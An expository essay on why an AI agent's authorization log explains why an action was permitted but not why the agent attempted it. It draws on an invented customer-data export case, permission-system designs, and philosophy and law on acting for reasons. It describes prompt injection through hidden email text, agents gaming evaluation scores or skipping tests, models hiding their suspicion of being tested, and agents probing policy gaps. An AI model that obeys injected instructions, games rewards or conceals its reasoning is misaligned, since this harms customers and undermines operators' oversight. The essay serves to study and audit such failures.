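# Why an AI agent's action was allowed and why the agent attempted it

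## How an AI agent's action is permitted and recorded

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. On each pass, the model reads its situation, writes some reasoning, requests an action and reads the result. The loop ends when the model stops requesting actions. Companies use agents to write software, produce research reports and answer customers.

*Building effective agents*, Anthropic's 2024 guide for developers, separates agents from workflows. In a workflow, programmers fix the order of the steps in code, while in an agent, the model picks the next step from what it has read so far. Someone who wants to know why an ordinary program exported a table can find the line that called the export function and read the condition above it. An agent's code has no condition that explains the export, because the model chose it and the code only carried it out.

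Most operators (the companies that deploy agents) check the actions a model chooses before they take effect. A permission system compares each requested action with a set of rules, allows or denies it, and records the decision along with the rule that produced it. The recorded rule explains why the action was allowed or denied, but not why the agent requested it.

### Once round the loop

In this invented case, an online retailer runs a customer-support agent that can read tickets and emails, look up orders, export data and write replies. At 02:14 one night, while working on ticket 4471, a complaint about a missing parcel, the agent exports the retailer's whole customer table.

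The pass that leads to the export begins when the harness, the program that runs the model, sends the model text containing the retailer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the ticket with its emails, and the results of the agent's earlier actions.

Current models then usually write a chain of thought, which is text for their own use, before giving an answer or calling a tool. According to Anthropic's technical documentation page *Thinking*, Claude uses this text to restate the problem, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop what fails. Like the reply, the chain of thought is generated text, and the model draws on it when writing the reply.

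A model converts the words it receives into long lists of numbers and produces new words from them. The intermediate numbers are usually called activations, the term used in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). A person who has the chain of thought can read it directly, but activations require special tools and trained interpretation.

The model cannot access the database itself, so it next makes a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, and other software runs the operation. For ticket 4471, the request names the export tool, the customer table and the ticket number. The model never receives the tool's code, only a description of the tool and the result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent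 tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

Before the tool runs, the permission system checks the request. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* says that the model determines which tools to call and the operator controls whether those calls execute. The operator can approve some tools in advance, block others, or require a person's approval. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may hold a valid credential and still lack authority for a particular request. The retailer's rule is that support agents may export customer data for open tickets. The requester is a support agent and ticket 4471 is open, so the verdict is "allow".

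The tool runs, the harness passes its output back to the model as more text, and the next pass begins. If the permission system had denied the request, the model would have received a rejection message instead of the output. Anthropic notes that Claude typically responds by trying a different approach or reporting that it could not proceed. A denial stops one call, but whatever led the model to make that call may still be in the text it reads on the next pass.

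### Who writes which record

Several programs take part in that pass, and each can keep its own record. The permission system writes the authorization log, which lists each verdict with its requester, action, target, time and rule. The harness can write the transcript, a full record of the run's instructions, chain of thought, tool calls and tool outputs, in order. The system that receives the request, here the customer database, may keep a third record of what it returned.

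For establishing what happened, a record the agent does not write has an advantage over a transcript produced by the agent or its harness. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) works through a constructed case in which a firm's agent logs the emails it sends, an authorization server logs the approvals that people gave, and a mail gateway logs what it delivered. At one point the agent's log carries a valid signature and lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway's log lists four. The paper also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness keeps about itself. A hash chain, which cryptographically ties each entry to the one before, flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

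Authorization logs record little that explains why an agent attempted an action. Anthropic's *Monitoring* documents the events that an organization can collect from Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products. The event for a permission decision records the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and whether a setting, an automated check or a person decided. Prompts and tool results are recorded as separate events, which include their content only if an administrator turns that on. None of the events has a field for the model's reasoning.

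Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers and operators to keep a transcript of every input and output of the model and of the software around it. This includes prompts, outside material such as web pages, reasoning traces, and the model's responses and actions, with timestamps and identifiers to put them in order. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that the logged reasoning cover how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. The software can record what an agent wrote about that influence, but the record does not establish whether the information actually affected the decision.

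Operators often do not have the whole transcript. Anthropic's programming interface never returns the raw chain of thought. It returns either a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newer models, an empty field with an encrypted copy that Anthropic's servers can decrypt. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, under which OpenAI withholds the raw text but provides summaries on request. (A company that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can store everything.) So the retailer might have a perfect authorization log for ticket 4471 but a transcript without the reasoning. The model's developer may have the missing text for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic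 and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored no data by default.

### Four histories behind one entry

The log entry for the export gives the time, the support agent's identity, the customer table, ticket 4471, the verdict "allow" and the rule that support agents may export for open tickets. At least four histories could have left exactly this entry:

- History A: the user, a support employee on the night shift, asked the agent for the export.
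- History B: one of the customer's emails contained text, invisible to a human reader, that told the agent to export the table, and the agent complied.
- History C: the agent took the table for a test copy with no real customers in it.
- History D: the retailer scores the agent's answers, and the agent exported the table because it expected a fuller answer to earn a higher score.

History B has a close real-life counterpart in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025 and Microsoft has since fixed. A malicious email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal private information without any action by the user. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Inboxes are vulnerable to prompt injection because, as Surapani and colleagues observe, an agent is allowed to read them and strangers can write to them.

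The other two unprompted histories are also plausible. History D resembles a case cited by Ezell and colleagues, in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. Anthropic found signs in its models' activations that they sometimes suspect they are being tested without writing this down. That suspicion is about the whole situation, while history C involves a mistake about one table, but the finding suggests that an agent's working assumption about what is real can be missing from its chain of thought.

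Verbs like "took" and "expected" need care when the subject is a machine. Ezell and colleagues face the same problem with what they call cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. They treat these as labels for observable flaws that are useful for suggesting hypotheses, without assuming a human-like mind. History C can still be tested on that reading, because it implies that if the agent's inputs had clearly marked the table as live, the agent would have been less likely to export it.

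An investigator cannot tell the four histories apart from the entry alone, because the entry is identical in all of them. Any procedure that infers the cause from the entry will give the same answer in all four, and that answer is right in at most one. Zhao and colleagues prove a result of this form for compliance with a policy. If two possible courses of events leave the same records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, then a sound rule that reads only those records has to return "undecidable". The theorem does not concern an agent's motives (the intent that Zhao and colleagues say cannot be determined is that of the human who approved an email), but it depends on the records being identical, and the same reasoning applies here. Signing the log would not help, since a signature makes the entry more trustworthy but leaves it the same in every history.

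Janssen (2026) makes a related point in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* about legal questions, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment. A bare action log records only that an action occurred, when it occurred, and whether the system permitted it, so it cannot settle a question whose answer depends on anything else. Janssen plans an experiment with expert panels and has not reported results, but the logical point does not really depend on them.

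### What the retailer would have to fix

The retailer needs to know the cause because each history requires a different fix. In history A, the agent did what an employee told it to do. If the employee had a legitimate purpose, there may be nothing to fix. If not, the problem is the employee's conduct, or a rule that grants access to every customer's records on the basis of one open ticket.

In history B, the agent needs protection from the mail it receives. Ezell and colleagues suggest filtering inputs more strictly and keeping agents away from known malicious sources. Surapani and colleagues would make the authorization decision also depend on where the content behind a request came from and whether that content is allowed to prompt the action. The retailer should also search its other tickets for the same hidden text, since the attacker may have sent more than one email.

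In history C, where filtering email would not help, the retailer has to find out what made the table look like a copy, and then either mark live and test data so that an agent can tell them apart or keep the two in separate systems. In history D, the scoring is at fault. For a badly specified reward, Ezell and colleagues propose redesigning the reward or communicating the goal of the task better. If the same scoring applies to every ticket, the agent probably collected more data than it needed on other tickets besides 4471.

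Whatever the reason for the export, the retailer should probably tighten the rule so that a support agent may export only the records of the customer who opened the ticket. The log by itself is enough to suggest this change, which would have blocked the export in all four histories. But the rule governs only one kind of action, so tightening it doesn't replace finding out why the agent attempted the export. An agent that obeys strangers' emails could still issue a refund on a stranger's instructions, and an agent that mistakes live data for a test copy might delete it next time. Scoring that rewards fuller answers will keep rewarding them when the agent gets them with other tools it is still allowed to use. In history A, the tighter rule may only make somebody's job harder.

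The transcript would distinguish some of the histories, because it contains the employee's request in A and the hidden text in B. But finding the hidden text shows only that the agent received the instruction, and the agent might have exported the table for another reason. C and D are harder to tell apart because their instructions, emails and tool calls could be identical. The remaining evidence would be the chain of thought, if anyone still has it, and the activations.

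We therefore need separate answers for why the permission system allowed the export for ticket 4471 and why the agent attempted it. The full answer to the first question is in the log: the ticket was open, and a rule let support agents export for open tickets.

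## What an authorization log means by "reason"

In access-control software, "reason" usually means the policy rationale, which is the rule and the facts that made the permission system allow or deny a request. The log entry for ticket 4471 gives a reason of this kind. A permission system's decision does not depend on the agent's motive, meaning whatever led the agent to make the request.

### How a permission system reaches a verdict

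Permission systems often divide the work between two components. An enforcement point allows or blocks requests to use a protected tool or data. A decision point determines whether each request should be allowed. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the component that "computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies". Administrators maintain these policies in a policy store. At the retailer, the enforcement point controls access to the export tool, and the rule about open tickets is one of the policies in the store.

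*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) sets a common format for the messages between the two components. A request names a subject (the user or machine that wants access), an action and a resource, and it may add context such as the time of day. The response must contain a single true or false. It may also contain reasons. In one example of a denial, the administrator gets "Request failed policy C076E82F" and the user gets "Insufficient privileges. Contact your administrator". Both messages explain why access was denied, but not why the user wanted it.

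The verdict can be written as a function:

$$d = f(p, a, r, c, P)$$

For ticket 4471, the terms are:

- $p$, the principal (another word for the subject): the support agent
- $a$, the action: export
- $r$, the resource: the customer table
- $c$, the context: 02:14, ticket 4471, and the fact that the ticket is open
- $P$, the policy: the retailer's rules, including the one about open tickets
- $d$, the decision: allow

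### What real systems record as the reason

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, has policies that permit requests and policies that forbid them. According to Cedar's documentation, the verdict is "allow" if at least one permitting policy applies and no forbidding policy does. Otherwise, including when no policy applies, the verdict is "deny". Cedar also returns a list of determining policies, which its glossary describes as "the reasons for that decision".

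In the documentation's example, a user named Jane asks to view Kevin's photo vacation.jpg. One policy lets Jane do anything with that photo. Another forbids everyone except the owner from viewing photos tagged "Private", as this one is. Cedar denies the request and lists only the prohibition as determining, although the permission also applied. If no policy had applied, Cedar would have denied the request with an empty list, so a denial can have no reason in this sense. Cedar's programming interface has a function called "reason", which returns a set of policy identifiers and nothing about why Jane wanted to see the photo.

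*Audit Annotations* describes the log labels of Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. One label holds the decision, and another holds a "Human-readable reason for the decision", which can be an empty string even when the decision is "allow".

The records in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* are more detailed. Each entry can include the question put to the policy, the input data, the result, the client's address, the time and the policy revision in force. If the rules have identifiers, the entry also lists those that evaluated successfully. No field is named "reason", but a reader can work out the policy rationale from the input and the rules. The documentation's sample entry records a request to read the page /salary/bob, with the result "true". Either a payroll clerk doing their job or a colleague snooping from the same client could have produced that entry.

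### What a good log can prove

An ordinary execution log shows that an export ran. Fatmi (2026) points out in *Faramesh* that it does not show whether the export ran because a rule permitted it, because no rule covered it, because a person approved it, or because enforcement failed. Faramesh is a design for a permission system that sits between agents and their tools and logs decisions instead of effects.

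Faramesh first converts each request into a standard form. In Fatmi's example, three differently worded requests to deploy a payments service to production all convert to the same form. The conversion discards the prompt, the chain of thought and any natural-language justification, because Fatmi considers an agent's reasoning too unstable to base enforcement on. The decision point then evaluates the standardized action against the policy and the current state of the system, and returns "permit", "defer" (for example, until a person approves) or "deny".

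The resulting record has seven fields: a sequence number, a hash of the action, the policy version, a hash of the system's state, the verdict, the time, and a hash of the previous record. (A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes.) Fatmi calls such a record complete if it contains enough information to do two things:

1. evaluate the request again under identical inputs and get the same verdict
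2. verify that nobody has altered the decision or its place in the order

Both must be possible without access to the agent's reasoning or to the systems that carried out the action. A record can therefore be complete in Fatmi's sense even when the whole chain of thought is lost. However, the hashes identify the action and the state without containing them, so the retailer can repeat the evaluation only if it has also kept the originals and the old version of its rules.

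If it has, it can test a new policy on past actions as well as check old verdicts. Fatmi's replay procedure does this without running the agent or any tool. The retailer could evaluate every export from the past year under the tighter rule, which allows only the records of the customer who opened the ticket. This would show which exports the new rule would have stopped and how many of those were probably legitimate work.

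A log can also be wrong because the code that writes it doesn't match the code that makes the decisions. A programmer may forget a logging call, or the logging code may reconstruct the details separately and get them wrong. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's *AGENTCAP* (2026), another permission system for agents, the same branch of the program produces both the decision and its record, from the same data. For an approved request, the system issues a token, a short-lived signed permission that the agent presents with its call. The system puts the record's identifier into the token before signing it, so anyone who holds the token can trace it to the decision. For a denied request, the system records the exact reason and issues no token.

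*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) adds the chain of delegation to the record. Suppose an employee gives a task to a planning agent, which passes part of it to a second agent. A log that names only the second agent doesn't show whose authority that agent acted on. Tallam's record lists every link in the chain and the policy clauses behind the verdict, so that an auditor can answer "why was this decision made?"

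Records from several systems that keep independent logs can support a stronger finding. In the constructed email case from Zhao and colleagues, the firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. For one email, the authorization server logged a user's approval of a particular recipient and attachment at 10:02:11. The mail gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and a matching attachment hash, and the agent's own log agreed with both records. That email complied with the policy. For another email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation by the user, but the server logged no approval. If the server's log is complete, this email refutes the firm's claim that all its emails complied. Supporting the claim is harder because it requires evidence that no email is missing from the records.

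### Why equal inputs give equal entries

The argument that an authorization entry cannot reveal the agent's motive has four premises:

1. The decision function reads the principal, action, resource, context and policy. It takes no motive as input.
2. Given the same inputs, it returns the same verdict and the same rationale.
3. The permission system writes the entry from those inputs and that result.
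4. The inputs were the same in all four histories behind ticket 4471.

It follows that all four histories left the same entry.

None of the systems above takes motive as an input, and Faramesh deliberately removes the agent's reasoning. An operator can add a field in which the agent declares a purpose, as AGENTCAP does. But the agent writes that field, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not treat it as a trusted assertion. An agent influenced by a malicious email could declare the same purpose as an honest agent.

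Fatmi and Tallam both make determinism a design requirement. It can fail in practice when a policy consults something that changes, such as a web service. Open Policy Agent can store the results of such lookups in the log entry so that a later replay gets the same answers, though it drops them when the entry grows too large. A failure of determinism would make the verdict harder to reproduce, but the logged reason would still not include the agent's motive.

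The third premise allows for an entry's extra fields, a time and perhaps a sequence number, which would differ between two runs of the same agent. These would help an investigator identify the motive only if one motive made an export at 02:14 more likely than another did.

The premise of equal inputs is the easiest to dispute, because whether it holds depends on the case and on how much the permission system reads. If the system also tracked where the content behind a request came from, as Surapani and colleagues propose, the malicious email would change the inputs and therefore the entry. Tallam's delegation chain might show that an employee asked for the export, if the request passed some of the employee's own authority to the agent. These improvements add only facts about the agent's surroundings, so an agent that mistook the table for a test copy and an agent that was after a higher score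 would still leave identical entries.

An independent record does not solve this problem either, although it solves a similar one. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their theorem about identical records with two possible worlds that leave the same agent log. In one of them, the agent also sent an email without approval and left it out of the log. A mail gateway can distinguish these worlds because the email passes through it. In all four histories of ticket 4471, the same export reaches the same database, so any further independent records of the export would also be the same.

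### What the entry does to the odds

The argument so far treats the entry as a whole, but measuring how strongly each part favors one motive over another is more informative. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged.

Let $H_B$ be the hypothesis that hidden text in an email was steering the agent on ticket 4471, and $H_D$ the hypothesis that the prospect of a higher score was. The entry contains a request $x$ and a verdict $d$. With the policy fixed, the ratio splits into two factors:

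$$\frac{P(x, d \mid H_B)}{P(x, d \mid H_D)} = \frac{P(x \mid H_B)}{P(x \mid H_D)} \times \frac{P(d \mid x, H_B)}{P(d \mid x, H_D)}$$

The second factor concerns the verdict. Given the request, the retailer's rule allows it with probability 1 whatever the motive, so this factor is 1/1 = 1. The rule and the request also determine the policy rationale, so including it leaves the factor at 1. The "allow" and the reason attached to it therefore provide no evidence for one motive over the other.

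The first factor concerns the agent's choice of request, and it can differ from 1. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that agents steered by this kind of hidden text export the whole table on 60 of 100 tickets. Agents pursuing a higher score do so on only 2 of 100, because they usually look up one customer's orders. The ratio is then 0.60/0.02 = 30. If the retailer thought score-seeking was 100 times as likely as hidden text before seeing the entry, it should now consider score-seeking only about three times as likely.

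So the entry does contain some evidence about motive, because the request is behavior, and behavior can be evidence of its causes. But the two probabilities come from experience with agents, which the permission system does not supply. The entry is also the same in every history, so it shifts the odds by the same factor of 30 in the same direction whichever history is true, and that direction is wrong if the scoring was the cause.

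The verdict's factor is exactly 1 only when the entry lists everything the decision depended on. AGENTCAP gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 by default and falls 30 percent with each denial. Its example policy for a bank requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. A single denial lowers a new agent's score to 0.56, and at the default recovery rate the agent would need 79 normal actions in a row to get back to 0.8. So an "allow" for a payment suggests that the agent has had no recent denials, which may be more likely under some motives than others. If the log also records the trust score, the verdict again adds no information.

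### Whether a long series of entries reveals the motive

Someone might object that one entry is an unfair test. Investigators often infer a person's aims from a pattern of conduct, and an agent that handles thousands of tickets leaves a long record to examine.

The objection is partly right. The likelihood ratios of successive requests multiply, provided that each ratio takes the earlier entries into account. If each of ten requests is 1.5 times as likely under one motive as under another, the ten together are about 58 times as likely. At the retailer, exports only when one employee is on shift would suggest that the employee asks for them. Large exports on nearly every ticket would fit the scoring, and exports clustered on tickets from one sender would fit malicious email.

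Denials can add to the pattern. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note that an agent can be observed while it probes for a gap in the policy, because each denial leaves a record. Under their default settings, the system removes an agent's authority to write data after its second anomaly and isolates the agent after its third. Still, repeated denials are weaker evidence of a bad motive in an agent than repeated attempts to open a locked door would be in a person. Claude typically tries another approach after a denial, so an agent with an innocent task might also collect several denials if a rule is badly written.

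A series of requests can't distinguish between two motives that lead to the same request at every step. Each ratio is then 1, so their product is also 1, however long the series. Suppose that one agent gives full answers because they help customers, and another because they earn a high score. As long as full answers do both, the two agents' logs will match. The logs can differ only on a ticket where a full answer would help the customer but lower the score, and the retailer may never have had such a ticket.

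A series of entries is also better evidence of an agent's habits than of its reason for any one action. An agent might export data on forty tickets to improve its score, then follow a stranger's instructions on ticket 4471. The forty earlier entries would make the score look like the obvious reason for the forty-first. Hidden text in a single email may produce only one unusual entry, which is not enough to form a pattern.

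Gaps in the log can also mislead. Operators can configure Open Policy Agent to omit classes of decisions from the log, and one example in its documentation drops every allowed request to a certain service. Open Policy Agent also discards entries when they arrive faster than a limit the operator sets. An investigator who treats such a log as complete could see a pattern created by the missing entries.

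A permission system can block a sequence of actions without knowing why the agent attempted it. Tallam describes an agent that reads confidential material and later tries to send something outside the company. Each step may be allowed by itself, but a system that keeps a record of the session can block the combination. This protects the data equally well whether the agent was confused, under attack or trying to get a better score.

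### When the permission is out of date

The policy rationale can be accurate even when the permission it describes no longer matches what the user wants. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it.

The order goes through because the user connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, which lets the agent present an access token that is still valid for checkout. The instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider, so the retailer never receives it. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer can show an order through the user's account, the provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. Each record may be accurate, as Luitel says, but none links the charge to the task. The user's latest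 instruction was missing from the decision function's context $c$.

Shorter permissions reduce the danger. A Faramesh permit can have a time limit, after which the system must evaluate the request again. An operator can revoke the permit sooner, but that does not undo an action already taken. Tallam requires every permission to expire and does not let a delegated permission outlast the original. In AGENTCAP's banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. These limits would not necessarily have stopped the shirt order, because if the rules don't take the user's instruction into account, the system can issue a new 30-second token for a purchase the user has just ruled out.

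Luitel therefore proposes sending the user's instruction with the request. The agent's provider would turn the user's words into limits that other systems can check, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchase, and the user would approve them before the agent starts. The provider would sign the limits together with a reference number for the task. The retailer would check the limits at checkout, and every company involved would log the same reference number. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already does some of this, with records that can show which limits the user approved.

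With such a check, the retailer would have refused the order for the shirt. Its log would show an attempted purchase, the verdict "deny" and the user's rule against buying as the reason. A reader of the log would still not know why the agent tried to buy a shirt after being told not to.

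## What it is to act for a reason

Philosophical work on what it means to act for a reason is mostly about people. Most philosophers now distinguish the reasons that favor an action from the reasons for which someone performs it. The full explanation of an action can differ from both, because it may include causes the agent did not know about.

### Three kinds of reason

A justifying reason, which philosophers also call a normative reason, is a consideration that counts in favor of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration the agent acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favor, but the government may have introduced it because several ministers own shares in a low-sugar drinks business.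 Reducing obesity would then be a justifying reason for the tax but not the government's motivating reason.

An explanatory reason is whatever explains the action. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing. As Othello sees it, he kills her because of her infidelity, so the supposed infidelity is his motivating reason. Since she wasn't unfaithful, infidelity can't explain the killing, but his belief in it can.

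The agent in history C made a similar mistake when it took the customer table for a test copy. It may have acted partly on the supposed fact that the table held no real customers. The explanation for its action is that mistake and whatever caused it, such as a misleading table name.

Through training, a score can also explain an action without motivating it. If the agent worked out during the run that a fuller answer would score higher, as in history D, the score was its motivating reason. But suppose the retailer had earlier trained the model on those scores, and the training had made exports more frequent. The scoring would then explain the export even if the model took no account of the score that night.

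The policy rationale in the log explains why the permission system allowed the export, but it is not a reason for the export in any of these senses. The open ticket made the export permissible but did not count in favor of it, just as a valid passport allows someone to go abroad but does not count in favor of going.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) connects intentional action with the question "Why?", when it is used to ask for a person's reason for acting. Someone who answers "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question, and the action was not intentional under the description used in the question. Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe themselves. Wiland's *Reasons for action* (2015) reports the related view that people who act for a reason typically know that reason in a distinctively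 first-personal way. If so, a person's own answer to "Why?" has special authority. It would take evidence to show that a language model's answer has the same authority.

When Donald Davidson published *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* in 1963, many philosophers believed that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example of Gilbert, who knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude. On the view then common, the decision explains the kneeling, but not by causing it. Davidson persuaded most of the field that reasons can be causes.

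In Davidson's account, a "primary reason" consists of a pro-attitude (a desire or some other favorable attitude) and a belief, as Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, explains. For example, someone wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson then argues as follows:

1. A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, yet not perform it for that reason.
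2. So something more than having the reason and performing the action must make it the reason for which the person acted.
3. The best candidate is that the reason caused the action.

Davidson gives the example of a person who wants to spare Charles pain and also wants him out of the way. Both desires favor the same act, and the person may be wrong about which one led to it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, the central point of the causal view is that we may have many reasons for what we do, and only a causal account can pick out the one we acted on.

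Davidson's opponents thought instead that a reason explains an action by placing it in a pattern that makes sense. But sparing Charles and getting rid of him both make sense of the act, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which was the reason. They also objected that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, while a desire to flip a switch is logically connected with flipping it. Davidson replied that causation holds between events, however we describe them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but it still describes two events, one of which caused the other.

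Davidson himself pointed out a gap in the causal answer. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused it to loosen, but he did not let go for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. A reason must cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. Many later philosophers require the reason to guide the action as it unfolds, though they disagree about what guidance involves.

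Deviant causal chains can also occur in software. Suppose the retailer's agent was pursuing a higher score and so discussed the export tool in its chain of thought, and a bug made the harness treat part of this text as a tool call. The pursuit of a higher score would have caused the export, but the agent would not have exported the table for that reason. So an investigator who shows that something in the transcript caused an action still has to show how it did so.

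### Dadson's unknown justification

Criminal courts meet a version of Davidson's problem when a fact would justify someone's act but played no part in their decision to act. The best-known case is *R v Dadson* (1850), described in *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law* (Smith, 1989). Dadson was a constable guarding a copse from which people had been stealing wood. A man named Waters came out with stolen wood, ignored Dadson's calls to stop, and ran. Dadson could not stop him any other way and shot him in the leg.

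The court assumed that the law allowed a constable to wound an escaping felon to arrest him. Stealing growing wood was a felony only if the thief had two previous convictions for it. Waters had repeated convictions, so he was a felon, but Dadson did not know this. The trial judge told the jury that a felony unknown to Dadson did not justify the shooting. The jury convicted Dadson of unlawfully shooting at Waters with intent to cause grievous bodily harm, and the judges who reviewed the case upheld the conviction. Westen's *Unwitting Justification* (2018) quotes the ruling that Dadson was not justified because he did not know at the time that Waters was committing a felony.

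That holding concerns what Dadson knew. He may well have fired for the purpose the law approved, which was to arrest the man. The Northern Irish case of Private Thain is closer to Davidson's argument because it was decided on the soldier's purpose. Thain shot and killed a fleeing man, Reilly, and said that he had fired in self-defense. The courts did not believe him. His lawyer also argued that the shot could have been justified as a means of arresting Reilly. The Court of Appeal held that Thain could not rely on this defense, because he had testified that he had decided not to shoot to make an arrest. Arresting Reilly was therefore not his reason for shooting, even if it would have been a good enough one.

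Glanville Williams, a scholar of criminal law, argued for many years that the judges had decided *Dadson* wrongly. Williams wrote that if unknown facts cannot justify an act, then a British soldier who kills an enemy in action while believing that he is killing his own drill sergeant is guilty of murder, which is preposterous. Smith agrees that this result would be preposterous, but thinks the soldier's case is different. The law defines murder as killing a person "under the Queen's peace", and an enemy soldier is not under it, so part of the crime is missing. Dadson's act had every element of the crime he was charged with, unless a defense made it lawful. Smith thinks that whether the defense should require knowledge of the justifying facts is a question of policy that logic can't settle. He would require it, since it is pure chance whether those facts exist, and the shooter's conduct is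 no better if they do.

*Testing Competing Theories* (2013) calls the two positions the deeds theory and the reasons theory. The deeds theory justifies conduct that avoids a greater harm, while the reasons theory gives a defense to a person who acts for the right reason. The practical difference is smaller than it looks. Westen, who favors the deeds theory, discusses Jill, who shoots Earl dead in a restaurant because she dislikes his nose. She doesn't know that Earl was about to murder a business rival and that shooting him was the only way to stop him. Westen argues that Jill is guilty of attempted murder either way, and that the two sides disagree only about whether to convict her of murder. Smith thinks a jury would be astonished to hear that a modern Dadson was not guilty of unlawfully shooting someone but was guilty of attempting to.

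Edwards (2023), in *Justification and Motivation*, defends a stricter form of the reasons theory. To be justified, a person must act for a reason that actually favors the action and that opposing reasons do not defeat. The person must also have reasonable grounds for believing this. In one of Edwards's cases, a doctor operates to prolong a patient's life. The patient has consented, but the doctor regards consent as irrelevant and so never properly checks for it. Edwards argues that the doctor is still culpable, and on his account she is not justified.

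An agent that would have tried to export the table with or without permission is like this doctor. The log correctly records that the agent had permission, but the permission did not influence what the agent attempted.

### Van Buren's forbidden purpose

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who used his valid credentials to search a law-enforcement database for an improper purpose. He knew from his training that his department allowed officers to use the database only for law enforcement. As part of an FBI operation, an acquaintance offered him around $5,000 to look up a license plate and find out whether a woman was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to obtain information by exceeding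 one's authorized access to a computer.

The Court reversed by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorized access by logging in with authorization and then obtaining information from parts of the computer that are off limits to them, such as particular folders, files or databases. Both sides agreed that Van Buren could use the system to retrieve license-plate information, so he did not violate this part of the statute, even though his motive was improper.

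The majority called its test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". It relied partly on the fact that the 1984 version of the law mentioned the user's purpose and Congress later removed that wording. It also argued that the government's reading would make an employee who sends a personal email from a work computer a criminal. The Court left open whether the gates consist only of technical barriers or also include limits in contracts and policies.

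Justice Thomas, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court's dissenters, argued that permission always depends on circumstances. A valet may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. On this view, Van Buren had no right to the record without a law-enforcement purpose. The majority said that the search "plainly flouted" his department's policy. It decided only that breaking such a policy on purpose is not the crime that Congress defined.

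The database had let the search through because it checked credentials, much as the retailer's permission system checked for an open ticket. A record of the search could be accurate in every field without showing that Van Buren had run it for money. The evidence of his purpose came from outside the database, in a deal that the FBI itself had arranged. (What the law should require when an AI agent misuses valid access is a separate matter.)

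### Whether a language model has motivating reasons

Dadson and Van Buren plainly acted for reasons, but it is less clear that a language model can. One argument that it can comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking the intentional stance toward a system means treating it as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicting that it will act on them. Dennett held that any system whose behavior this method predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires. In earlier work, he discussed a chess program that a designer had described as thinking it should get its queen out early. The description was useful and accurate, although that aim was not written anywhere in the program's code.

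The best argument for taking this stance toward the retailer's agent is that it helps predict what the agent will do. Someone who assumes the agent is trying to resolve ticket 4471 can predict that it will look up the order and will probably try another way if the permission system denies the request. Nobody could make these predictions by working through the model's activations one by one.

The opposing view is that only mechanisms explain what a model produces, and that talk of its reasons is at best a convenient shorthand. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan warns against taking words like "believes" and "knows" literally. A language model on its own computes which words are likely to follow a piece of text. If it completes a sentence about the first person on the Moon with "Neil Armstrong", it has, on this account, answered a question about which words are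 likely to come next, not about the Moon.

The mechanist's best argument is that the people who wrote the training data acted for reasons and constantly described them, so a model that reproduces the patterns in their writing will look purposeful whether or not anything inside it works as a purpose. If so, the success of the intentional stance is weak evidence that the model has purposes.

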